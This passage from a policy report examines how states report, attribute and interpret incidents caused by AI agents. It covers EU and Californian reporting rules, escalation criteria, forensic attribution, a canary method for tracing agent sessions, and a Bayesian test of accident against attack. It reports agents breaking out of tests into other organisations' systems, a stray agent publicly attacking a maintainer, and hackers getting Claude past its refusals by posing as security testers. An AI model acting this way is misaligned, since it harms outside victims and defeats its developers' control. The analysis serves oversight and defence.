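| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements and disrupted critical infrastructure | High-risk rules postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force, with enforcement since 2 August |
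| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, as a way to comply with Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | In force since January |

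Article 73 has the most detailed rules but currently the least practical effect. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that it covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* notes that a provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. But an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the regulation postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it probably obliges hardly anyone to report before then.

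Article 55 matters more for the companies behind the 2026 incidents. It requires them to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures, and the European Commission has published a form for these reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amending regulation also made the AI Office the recipient of serious incident reports and the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Those systems would include many of the leading developers' own agents.

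The definition of a serious incident leaves a lot out. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A payment system that restarts after two days might not qualify. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not the RubyGems or wiki cases, and Euractiv concluded that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. The Next Web observed that a wiki full of agents does not count as a security breach or as serious harm under the code.

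Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers incidents of this kind. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, but developers also run unreleased ones, as in the Medicare case.

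The AI Office still sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their summer incidents after the office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

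None of these rules gives a foreign victim state a right to be told. OpenAI's governance framework makes one of its American companies responsible for complying with SB 53 and its Irish subsidiary responsible for the EU code. There is no counterpart for Australia. The AI Office therefore received a report about a break-in at a company in New York, while Australia had no legal right to a report about its own Medicare portal. An EU member state is better placed than most, because any company that offers a model in the EU must deal with the AI Office, wherever it is based. Other states depend on the regulator's goodwill. The AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if a confidentiality arrangement exists. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but mentions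 no foreign recipient.

Governments can learn of some incidents through companies' voluntary disclosures. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the framework as a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. Foreign governments can read the published reports, but the company chooses what to include and when to publish.

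### Eight criteria, tried on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked which incidents would meet an agreed test for when governments should contact one another. Their eight criteria form a sequence with three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident requires international coordination, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. They left out intent because officials can rarely determine it in the first hours, and because the international rules for disease outbreaks apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

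Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate". One was an espionage campaign by a group linked to the Chinese state that used Anthropic's Claude. Two were Russian influence operations, one of which planted disinformation for AI models to learn from. The other two each consisted of many small harms. In one, xAI's Grok produced sexualised fake images at about 6,700 an hour. In the other, some 500,000 weekly users of ChatGPT showed signs of psychological crisis. No single image or conversation would have met the test for escalation, so the harms had to be counted together, which neither the EU's rules nor California's provide for.

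Two incidents received an "alert". In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, the only loss-of-control case in the set, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. Loss of developer control is meant to trigger escalation at once, so an "alert" is surprisingly mild. This is probably because nobody can tell whether a developer has lost control without knowing who the developer is, and an affected state often wouldn't know either.

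The other three cases were ruled out. In an alleged ricin plot in India, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In another case, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI had not caused the harm. The third, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, was ruled out because existing regulations exclude military systems. That exclusion could matter a great deal between rival governments, because they would badly need to discuss an incident involving a military AI agent.

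Ten cases are few, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The study's most useful finding concerns rules that apply only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model's weights being stolen, or its agent leaving a test, but not see what happens next on other people's computers. The victims see the damage but not the cause. If the duty to report begins only when somebody can connect the damage to its cause, the developer and the victims may both stay silent. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds a billion dollars. The one trigger the study found in the law that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls.

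They would require immediate escalation for a short list of events, even if no one has been hurt. They consider this justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

In the hypothetical case, agents in state B have halted payment clearing in state A. On the first evening, A's officials could apply the criteria roughly as follows.

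| Criterion | State A's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Yes, agents sent the commands |
| 2. Does an existing rule exclude the case? | Not for a private firm's agents; possibly for a military system |
| 3. Did the AI help with mass-casualty weapons, did someone take model weights, or did the developer lose control? | Unknown to A |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Unknown without the firm's records |
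| 5. Is there harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe? | Financial harm, and severe if clearing stays down |
| 6. Does containment require international coordination? | Yes, the machines are in B |
| 7. Is there permanent damage with effects in other countries? | Probably not, if banks can settle later |
| 8. Was it a near miss that reveals a wider weakness? | Not for A, but perhaps for countries with similar clearing systems |

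Severe harm and the need for B's help are together enough for "escalate". But suppose the agents had entered the clearing system the night before and not yet touched anything. There would be no harm to measure, and the decision would depend on the third criterion. The firm in B might know whether it was met, but might have no duty to tell A or even its own regulator.

### Whether more reporting would help

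Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least reason to share it, which is the case for more reporting. Pooled reports can also show a pattern. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached a software registry, a health portal and another AI company. Each case looked fairly minor at first, but an official who saw all three would have had reason to ask OpenAI what else its agents were doing.

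The objection that officials would miss a serious report among many trivial or mistaken ones has some force. OpenAI alone had sent out many notices by October, and a rule covering every odd action by every developer's agents would produce far more. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion that is always met, such as continuous low-level harm to users in many countries, is useless for deciding when to escalate. They suggest reacting to abnormal changes in the rate of such harm, as banks do with fraud losses, though regulators would first need agreed categories and years of data. False alarms could also increase distrust between rivals. If B warned A about stray agents and A's investigators found nothing, A might suspect that B had another reason for prompting the search.

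The Medicare delay, sometimes cited for this objection, is weak support for it because the problem was where OpenAI's email went and what it said. There is no sign that other reports crowded it out. There are no published figures on how many AI incident reports governments receive or how many turn out to be wrong, so nobody can yet say at what volume overload would begin.

Requiring developers to always report a small set of events would meet much of the objection, provided the reports go to an office staffed at night. An obvious candidate would be an agent breaking out of a test into another organisation's network. Developers could report minor oddities to a regulator in monthly batches. The EU's experience suggests that the wording of a rule matters as much as its deadline. OpenAI already had to report serious incidents without undue delay, yet the AI Office learned about RubyGems without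 a formal report from the company. The lack of a report would have been harder to defend if the rule had named this kind of event instead of leaving the developer to judge its seriousness. Such a rule would still have to name a recipient in the affected state, which no current rule outside the EU does.

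## Tracing an incident to a machine, a developer and a state

If no developer comes forward, the affected state has to work backwards from the traces in its own networks. Investigators have done this with human intruders since at least 1986, when Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at a laboratory in California, noticed intruders in its computers. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) recounts how he worked for months with telephone companies and with police in the United States and West Germany until they caught the intruders. Some of the clues used to trace humans are useless for an AI agent. Better clues exist, but they are mostly in the records of private companies, which may be in a country that does not want to help.

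### How investigators work

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, with questions at three levels.

At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what happened next. They collect internet addresses, domain names, malicious programs and the commands the intruder gave. A rented server can lead them to the rental company's customer records, and reused code can connect two operations. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two programs shared code that was not widely available.

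At the operational level, analysts try to determine what kind of attacker was responsible. They combine the technical findings with other information, such as the political context or signs of an insider's help, and develop competing explanations. They also consider what the operation required. Building Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant, and centrifuges of the same type to test the program on. Few governments, and probably no private group, could have done that.

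At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts judge who is responsible and why. They assess whether the attacker intended the damage, since a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger or a mistake during reconnaissance. Rid and Buchanan want them to challenge the analysts' conclusions and, if enough is at stake, to have a second team repeat the work.

Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. Investigators can use a log file to establish how someone entered a network, but rarely why, so other sources become more important. In 1998 American officials discovered that intruders had been taking data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a case known as Moonlight Maze. The investigators also used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images to see whether suspected buildings had recently received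 communications equipment. This let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with strong intelligence services can attribute intrusions better than even very capable companies.

Investigators can also connect technical evidence to an organisation by identifying a person involved. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked the online name "cpyy", which appeared repeatedly in a series of computer break-ins, to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album included pictures of military hats and an office building that the researcher identified as the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

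Attribution is a matter of degree, so analysts use graded terms such as "likely" or "with high confidence". How confident they can be depends on the investigators' skill, the adversary's care and the time available. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious case political events may move faster than the investigation. A government whose payment system is down may have to respond before even the best investigators can finish.

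### How long it has taken

The table gives the time between five well-known cyberattacks becoming public and the first formal accusation by the US government.

| Incident | Became public | Formal accusation | Interval | State accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, theft and release of company data | November 2014 | December 2014 | Under a month | North Korea |
| WannaCry, which locked computers worldwide and demanded ransom | May 2017 | December 2017 | 7 months | North Korea |
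| NotPetya, which destroyed data in Ukraine and then far beyond | June 2017 | February 2018 | Almost 8 months | Russia |
| Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 months | Russia |
| SolarWinds, espionage through updates of widely used software | December 2020 | April 2021 | 4 months | Russia |

The dates for Sony come from Davis and colleagues, and those for WannaCry from *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). All five intervals end when the US government spoke publicly, and it may have known earlier. Security companies blamed Russia for NotPetya months before any Western government did. In the SolarWinds case, US agencies called the hackers "likely Russian in origin" after about three weeks, and named Russia's foreign intelligence service in April. A government may wait to protect its sources, to persuade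 allies to join the attribution, or because it sees little to gain. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* notes that the law professor Jack Goldsmith argued just after the WannaCry statement that naming and shaming does not deter state hackers.

Sony was the quickest case. The FBI gave three technical reasons for blaming North Korea but said it could not share the evidence behind them, and some experts remained doubtful. With OpenAI's help, Australia took twelve days to understand the Medicare access. A cooperative developer can evidently save far more time than a good forensic team.

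The Olympic Destroyer malware shows the risk of relying on early clues. It took down the organisers' Wi-Fi and website during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang on 9 February 2018. Researchers soon found similarities to code by North Korean and Chinese groups. One component contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, and this record exactly matched one in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the component was built with newer tools than the record listed. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program so that investigators would blame North Korea. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. A government that had to respond within a day or two could easily have accused the wrong country.

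### Habits that an agent does not have

Several of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe depend on hackers being people with jobs. Five Chinese officers whom the United States indicted in 2014 kept Shanghai office hours, and their equipment was inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. An agent can work at any hour. The agent in the Medicare case entered the portal at about four in the morning in Canberra, which was late morning in California. An analyst might have inferred that a person in California was controlling the intrusion. The location would have been right, but nobody had told the agent to enter the portal.

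Language is no longer much help in tracing an incident either. In an espionage operation called Careto, slang in file names and an encryption key revealed that the programmers spoke Spanish. A model can write in whichever language its user or the task requires. Typing errors used to suggest an inexperienced or careless attacker, but an agent makes few of them.

The scale of an operation is now weaker evidence of who had the resources to run it, because a single test produced the hundreds of intruders at Hugging Face. The choice of target is also less informative. Intelligence officers usually go after what their superiors want, while an AI agent may enter a system because it is in the way of an unrelated task. A person who deletes logs probably fears being caught, but an AI agent may delete them as a side effect of its work.

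*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which applies intelligence methods to AI loss of control, points out that a stray agent has no ideology or associates to investigate. It does have a lineage, meaning the lab that built it, the training that shaped it and the setting in which somebody deployed it. Investigators can trace this lineage early on, but doing so becomes harder once the agent acquires computers and accounts of its own. The evidence could therefore get worse while the affected state waits for it to improve. This is less of a danger with most human intruders, who tend to make more mistakes the longer they stay.

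### Identifying the model

Speed is often the first sign of an agent. In a 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's Claude made several requests a second at peak times, which no person could have done by hand. To identify the model, investigators can compare the agent's wording, code and reactions to obstacles with those of known models. If the agent answers messages, they can also ask it test questions. A few hundred commands to a payment system would give them much less evidence. The operator can also make a model harder to identify by changing how it writes and behaves, through instructions or further training.

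Resemblance between models can also mislead investigators. A model trained on another's outputs, a process called distillation, may pick up the other's turns of phrase, so an agent that sounds like Claude may not be running on an American company's model. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation since at least late 2024, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

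Correctly identifying the model leads investigators only to its developer, who may have nothing to do with the incident if the model is open-weight. If someone has stolen a closed model's weights, its fingerprint leads to the victim of the theft. Shared tools pose a similar problem. The hackers in the 2025 campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for testing security, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Thousands of people use them legitimately, so finding these programs on a victim's network does little to identify the attacker.

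An agent could instead carry an identifier, such as a cryptographic signature that a website can check, as a police officer can look up a number plate. Some companies already sign their commercial agents' requests. If OpenAI had done this for every agent, the signatures would have settled the Medicare case within minutes. But developers have little reason to give an identifier to an agent they believe is confined to a test, and the agents that reached Hugging Face were of this kind. Criminals would leave the identifier off, and a saboteur might try to steal someone else's.

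### Joining the victim's evidence to the provider's

When an AI agent attacks someone, the victim and the vendor (the company that hosts the model) each have only half of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who can see network traffic and harmful actions but not the account behind them. The vendor logs every call to the model, with the time, input, output and customer account. It cannot see what the agent then does elsewhere, and it has no efficient way to find the right session from a report of an attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated half of the same incident, and nobody knew whose agents they were until the two investigations were connected.

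Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the halves with a "canary", a piece of distinctive content that the agent will read. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force, places the canary where the agent is active. It could be an invented reference code in a support message.
2. The agent reads the message and passes the text to its model.
3. The body tells the vendor what to look for and gives it a narrow time window.
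4. The vendor searches its logs, finds the session and identifies the account.

An operator who wants to avoid detection could remove the code by having another program rewrite incoming text. For such cases, the canary consists of properties that the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a web page, so removing them would make the agent worse at its job. In tests on real agents, exact codes worked almost every time when the operator was not trying to hide, and canaries based on needed properties held up against attempts at evasion.

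The method depends on several conditions that a dispute between states could easily disrupt. The agent must still be active and reading, so the method would have been useless in the Medicare case, where the agent had left months earlier. Investigators must ask the right vendor or a great many vendors. The vendor must keep its logs, search them faithfully and not warn its customer. Chocron and colleagues exclude vendors that collude with the operator, as well as models that operators run on their own machines. They also acknowledge that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases, and they see the main difficulty as the number of cases to come. A government in a crisis would value the method mainly for its speed.

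Once investigators have identified the account, they can ask for the customer's name, payment details and login addresses. These lead to a person or a company, unless the customer used a stolen card, a reseller or a front company. Cloud providers have similar records for the machines that run the agent. An intelligence service would expect investigators to check all these records.

The last step is to link the customer to a government. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three findings: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. None of them implies another. A state's own system might act without orders, for example, or a minister might direct a private firm's agent. Even perfect records of the machine and the account would not settle who commanded the deployment, and international law has its own tests for that.

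### A developer accuses a state

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and informed affected organisations and the authorities. In a report published on 13 November, it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a handful.

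The hackers got Claude to take part by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as when to exploit a weakness and which data to take. Unlike a victim, Anthropic could start from the account logs and look towards both the hackers and their targets. But it could see only how the hackers used Claude.

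The report barely explains why Anthropic thought the group was Chinese. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, noted that the company claimed "high confidence" without disclosing how it had identified the hackers. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. He said there was more that he could not reveal.

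The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these reasons, but outsiders cannot check it. A pattern of activity during office hours is easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan say of all such patterns. Klein estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The office-hours pattern was visible here only because people still had to approve Claude's work. If a later group needs no approvals, investigators will not have that evidence.

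China denied the accusation the next day. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the specifics and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and file signatures an intruder uses. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without them, potential victims could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would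 use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught, when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be seen and were sending Washington a message. Her observation would also fit a third party that wanted China to be blamed, though she did not propose this.

The attribution may well be correct, and a company that learns of an attack through its own product has good reason to warn others. But another government could not have based a serious response on the published evidence. Such accusations have since become common. One Anthropic report on misuse in September 2026 covered more than 30 labelled groups.

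### Whose word other governments believe

Evidence does not seem to affect whether a state denies an accusation. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed thefts from at least 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army. Davis and colleagues recount that Mandiant published details of the suspected buildings and three of the people involved, along with more than 3,000 indicators of compromise. China's foreign ministry called this "groundless criticism", and responded in much the same way twelve years later to a report from Anthropic that gave far less evidence. The evidence matters more to third countries and independent experts. Some of them doubted Mandiant too, including the analyst Jeffrey Carr, who thought it had not properly excluded other culprits.

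Davis and colleagues list what makes an accuser credible: strong evidence, technical skill, a good record, a reputation for objectivity, and an open method with independent review. Governments may have the best evidence but are often least able to publish it. Some have stated that international law does not require them to publish it, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. They may also prefer not to have clear rules. Efrony, in *An International Attribution Mechanism*, argues that states active in cyberspace stay silent or ambiguous to preserve their own freedom to operate.

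Companies publish more, but people question their motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by Anthropic's report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports. OpenAI's account of the Medicare access was easier to believe because it damaged OpenAI. For the same reason, a developer's admission that its own agent caused harm deserves more trust than its claim that a foreign government caused the harm or that a saboteur was to blame for the agent's behaviour.

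Careful wording can limit the damage from an uncertain accusation. In the distillation dispute, the US agencies named four Chinese developers and said the activity was "likely with Chinese government awareness", stopping short of claiming that the government directed it or certainly knew about it. Beijing still dismissed the claims as groundless. American and Chinese scholars have treated public accusations as a source of friction in their own right. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, by Levite, Lu and colleagues, includes chapters on Washington's purposes, poorly supported accusations and how attribution looks from China.

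Rid and Buchanan nevertheless favour openness. Published details make an accuser more credible, let outside experts correct mistakes and help other potential victims defend themselves. Publicity can also produce new evidence. The operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report, and that speed suggests a small and alert organisation. An AI agent that nobody is directing may not change its behaviour when its activities make the news, but the coverage might help its developer recognise it.

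### An independent attribution body

One way to address the lack of trust is to leave attribution to people who do not answer to any government. In a study funded by Microsoft, Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research organisations in many countries. States could volunteer information but not join, because they keep evidence secret, accuse one another for political reasons and would steer the consortium away from their own operations.

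A victim would apply to the consortium and open its networks to a small team. The consortium would choose its cases, as the US Supreme Court does, and a minority of members could be enough to accept a case. Members would analyse the evidence separately, giving less weight to clues that are easy to fake, and then try to agree. They would let the parties respond, then publish a conclusion, how confident they are in it and any dissenting opinions, and leave punishment to others.

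Davis and colleagues admit two of the proposal's weaknesses. Some cases cannot be solved without government intelligence, and it is unclear who would pay. A reader commenting on the summary by the Internet Governance Project, a research group, called the exclusion of states "naive". Investigators need to be able to compel people to hand over evidence and punish them for lying, which only states can do.

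*An international attribution mechanism for hostile cyber operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) examines whether an international body for attributing cyberattacks is feasible. According to a University of Reading summary, Shany and Schmitt thought that states with significant cyber capability do not want one. They expected more support from states that cannot investigate for themselves, states that want others to join their accusations, and organisations that impose sanctions for cyberattacks.

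AI agents increase the need to compel evidence. The consortium would rely heavily on the victim opening its networks, but a vendor, who may be the suspect, holds much of the evidence about an agent. Some members would come from technology companies, which today might include the developer under investigation or its competitors, although the proposal allows members to withdraw from a case. But state B might show a firm's logs to a neutral team when it would never show them to state A's intelligence service. Such a team would probably arrive too late to guide the first response, but it could help end a dispute.

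### How far state A gets on its own

In the invented case, agents in state B have halted state A's payment clearing, and state C may be behind it. A's investigators would be able to establish roughly this much.

| Question | What A can find out alone | What it needs from B |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | The addresses that send the commands, and the data centre they belong to | Whether the commands start there or only pass through |
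| Which agent and model? | That the commands come at machine speed, and perhaps the model family | Confirmation from the firm's records |
| Whose account? | Very little, unless the model's vendor is in a friendly country | The customer's name, payments and login addresses |
| What task? | Guesses from the pattern of commands | The instructions and the agent's written reasoning |
| Which government, if any? | Whatever its intelligence services can learn about B and C | Access to the firm's staff and systems, and to officials in B |

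Without B's help, the forensic trail ends at the account. Beyond that point, A depends on its intelligence services. If they have no source in B, A should claim only what its evidence supports. It might have high confidence that the commands come from machines in B, moderate confidence that they come from this firm's agents, and no judgement yet about who directed them.

That would be hard to say in public during a dispute. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts tend to find what their superiors expect. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. Investigators in A could make the same mistake if they traced an incident to a firm in B and assumed that B's government was responsible.

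A has one advantage over Australia in the Medicare case, because the agents are still active. It could put a canary into the clearing system's error messages and ask B to have the firm search its logs. A could keep part of the marked text to itself and, if B agrees to the search, check whether the logs that come back contain that part. A match would be good evidence that the logs belong to the right session, but it would not prove that nobody had removed the lines showing who set the task.

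C's involvement would be the hardest to discover. If C's officers had rented an account under a false name, the payment and login records might expose them. If they had tampered with the firm's systems, the logs could show only a customer running an ordinary task, and it would take a close examination of the firm's computers to reveal the intrusion. B would have to examine the computers or let someone else do it, and A would have to believe the result even though it would clear B's government of blame.

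## Telling an accident from sabotage or an attack

If state B opened all its records, state A's investigators could identify the data centre, firm, model and customer account behind the halt in payment clearing and still not know whether anyone had intended it. Intent used to be easier to infer. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that earlier studies of cyber attribution assume that a human operator directs each action. On that assumption, finding the person at the keyboard also gave investigators good evidence that the person meant to break in. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a record of them does not show what anyone asked it to do.

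*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that proving a state's system acted does not show who commanded it. An officer in B might have exceeded his orders, or a government AI agent might have strayed from a harmless exercise. Chocron and colleagues define intentional harm by the operator's purpose in deploying the agent, but the agent's behaviour is a poor guide to that purpose. *Signals in the Noise* expects a runaway agent to do harm as a side effect of acquiring resources. An agent that collects passwords and computers to keep itself running behaves much like a military hacker preparing an attack.

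### NotPetya: an attack that spread too far

A state can also intend an attack without intending most of the damage. In 2017 Sandworm, a group of Russian military hackers, broke into the update server of a Ukrainian company that makes M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program. They hid the malicious program NotPetya in an update on 22 June and activated it on 27 June. NotPetya spread by itself between computers and destroyed their data. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021), a study of cyber operations against Ukraine, gives an estimate of 500,000 disabled computers in Ukraine alone. The program reached organisations in 65 countries, and one of those organisations was Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

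Maschmeyer attributes this scale to "a loss of control". The hackers had spent only six months on NotPetya and could hardly have predicted how it would move through hundreds of thousands of systems. Forensic analysts concluded that the hackers had underestimated how well it would spread. The same group's next program, BadRabbit, supports this reading. It took twelve months to develop and used largely the same code, but victims had to click on a fake update to install it, its encryption was reversible, and it hit only about 200 targets. A group that was content with NotPetya's reach would have had little reason to add those limits. This is still an inference from the hackers' behaviour, since outsiders have no access to the decisions made in Moscow.

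Several common clues to intent would have misled an investigator of NotPetya:

- **Appearance.** The program displayed a ransom demand, as a criminal's would, but the payment address was fake and no decryption key existed.
- **Victims at home.** Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the program had infected Russian computers too, Fortune (2018) reported.
- **Timing.** Maschmeyer found no link to Russia's military or diplomatic moves.
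- **Gain.** The attack lowered Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5 percent, but the country kept its course towards the European Union.
- **Losses.** The security company ESET put 80 percent of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In money, most of it fell elsewhere. Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, attributes at most $560 million of an estimated $10 billion to Ukraine, and perhaps $245 million to Russia. His Russian figure is a rough extrapolation from Western companies' losses.

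The way in was more revealing, because an attacker who starts from Ukrainian accounting software is probably after Ukrainian businesses.

The NotPetya malware cost the Danish shipping company Maersk about $300 million, but the state behind it was targeting someone else. For Denmark, it therefore fell somewhere between an accident and an attack. State A should also ask whether it was the intended victim, because state B might have set its AI agents on state C and lost control of them.

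### The evidence of intent

Six kinds of evidence help to separate the explanations. None of them is enough by itself.

| Evidence | Fits an accident | Fits an attack by B | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A system related to the agent's task, or of no use to B | A system whose failure helps B in the dispute | An agent may enter an important system because it is in the way |
| Timing | No relation to events | Just before an ultimatum or a military move | In a long dispute, almost any date looks significant |
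| Gain | B loses as much as A | B gains and A cannot easily recover | C may gain as well, and attacks can fail |
| The system's own logs | A harmless task and a trail of failed attempts at it | Instructions that name the target | B can edit the logs, and sabotage may leave them looking innocent |
| Prompt disclosure | B reports the incident before A asks | B stays silent or denies what A can prove | B may not know yet, or may be hiding something else |
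| Help with containment | B stops the agents and hands over what they took | B delays while the damage grows | B may be unable to stop them, or may help once the damage is done |

A can judge the target, the timing and the gain for itself on the first day, but these clues were poor guides in the NotPetya case. C could also arrange all three by tampering with agents in B during a dispute and steering those agents to a system that A cares about. The logs, the disclosure and the help are more informative because B has to act to supply them, but this also means B can shape them.

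In a case of misuse, the criminal usually wants something, such as a ransom, and B's police have as much reason as A's to find them. B arresting a suspect and letting A question them would be fairly good evidence against an attack by B. Sabotage is the hardest to distinguish from an accident, because in both cases the firm and B's government are honestly surprised and may well help. Only traces of tampering in the firm's own systems would show that it was sabotage.

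### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a judgement. A's analysts begin with a prior for each explanation, the probability they give it before seeing the evidence. They then estimate a likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the explanation were true. The new probability of an explanation *H*, given evidence *E*, is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all four explanations).

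The figures below are illustrative because there are too few cases to estimate real ones. Each of the last three columns gives the likelihood, followed by the resulting probability.

| Explanation | Prior | B discloses at once and shares logs | B stays silent and the target is strategic | B discloses, but an attacker could fake this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 60% | 0.5 → 82% | 0.05 → 30% | 0.5 → 75% |
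| Misuse | 25% | 0.2 → 14% | 0.1 → 25% | 0.2 → 12.5% |
| Attack | 10% | 0.05 → 1.4% | 0.4 → 40% | 0.4 → 10% |
| Sabotage | 5% | 0.2 → 2.7% | 0.1 → 5% | 0.2 → 2.5% |

If B discloses at once, the products are 0.30 for an accident, 0.05 for misuse, 0.005 for an attack and 0.01 for sabotage. They add up to 0.365, so the probability of an accident is 0.30 divided by 0.365, or 82 percent. Disclosure is ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so the odds of an accident rather than an attack rise from 6:1 to 60:1.

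If B stays silent and the target is strategic, an attack becomes the most probable explanation, at 40 percent. But a government that retaliated in every such case would, on these figures, hit an innocent government three times out of five.

In the last column, an attacker fakes disclosure with a probability of 0.4. The probability of an attack stays at 10 percent because B's disclosure is exactly as likely under an attack as it is on average across the four explanations. The disclosure still favours an accident over misuse and sabotage, but it does not help A judge whether B attacked, which is what A mainly wants to know.

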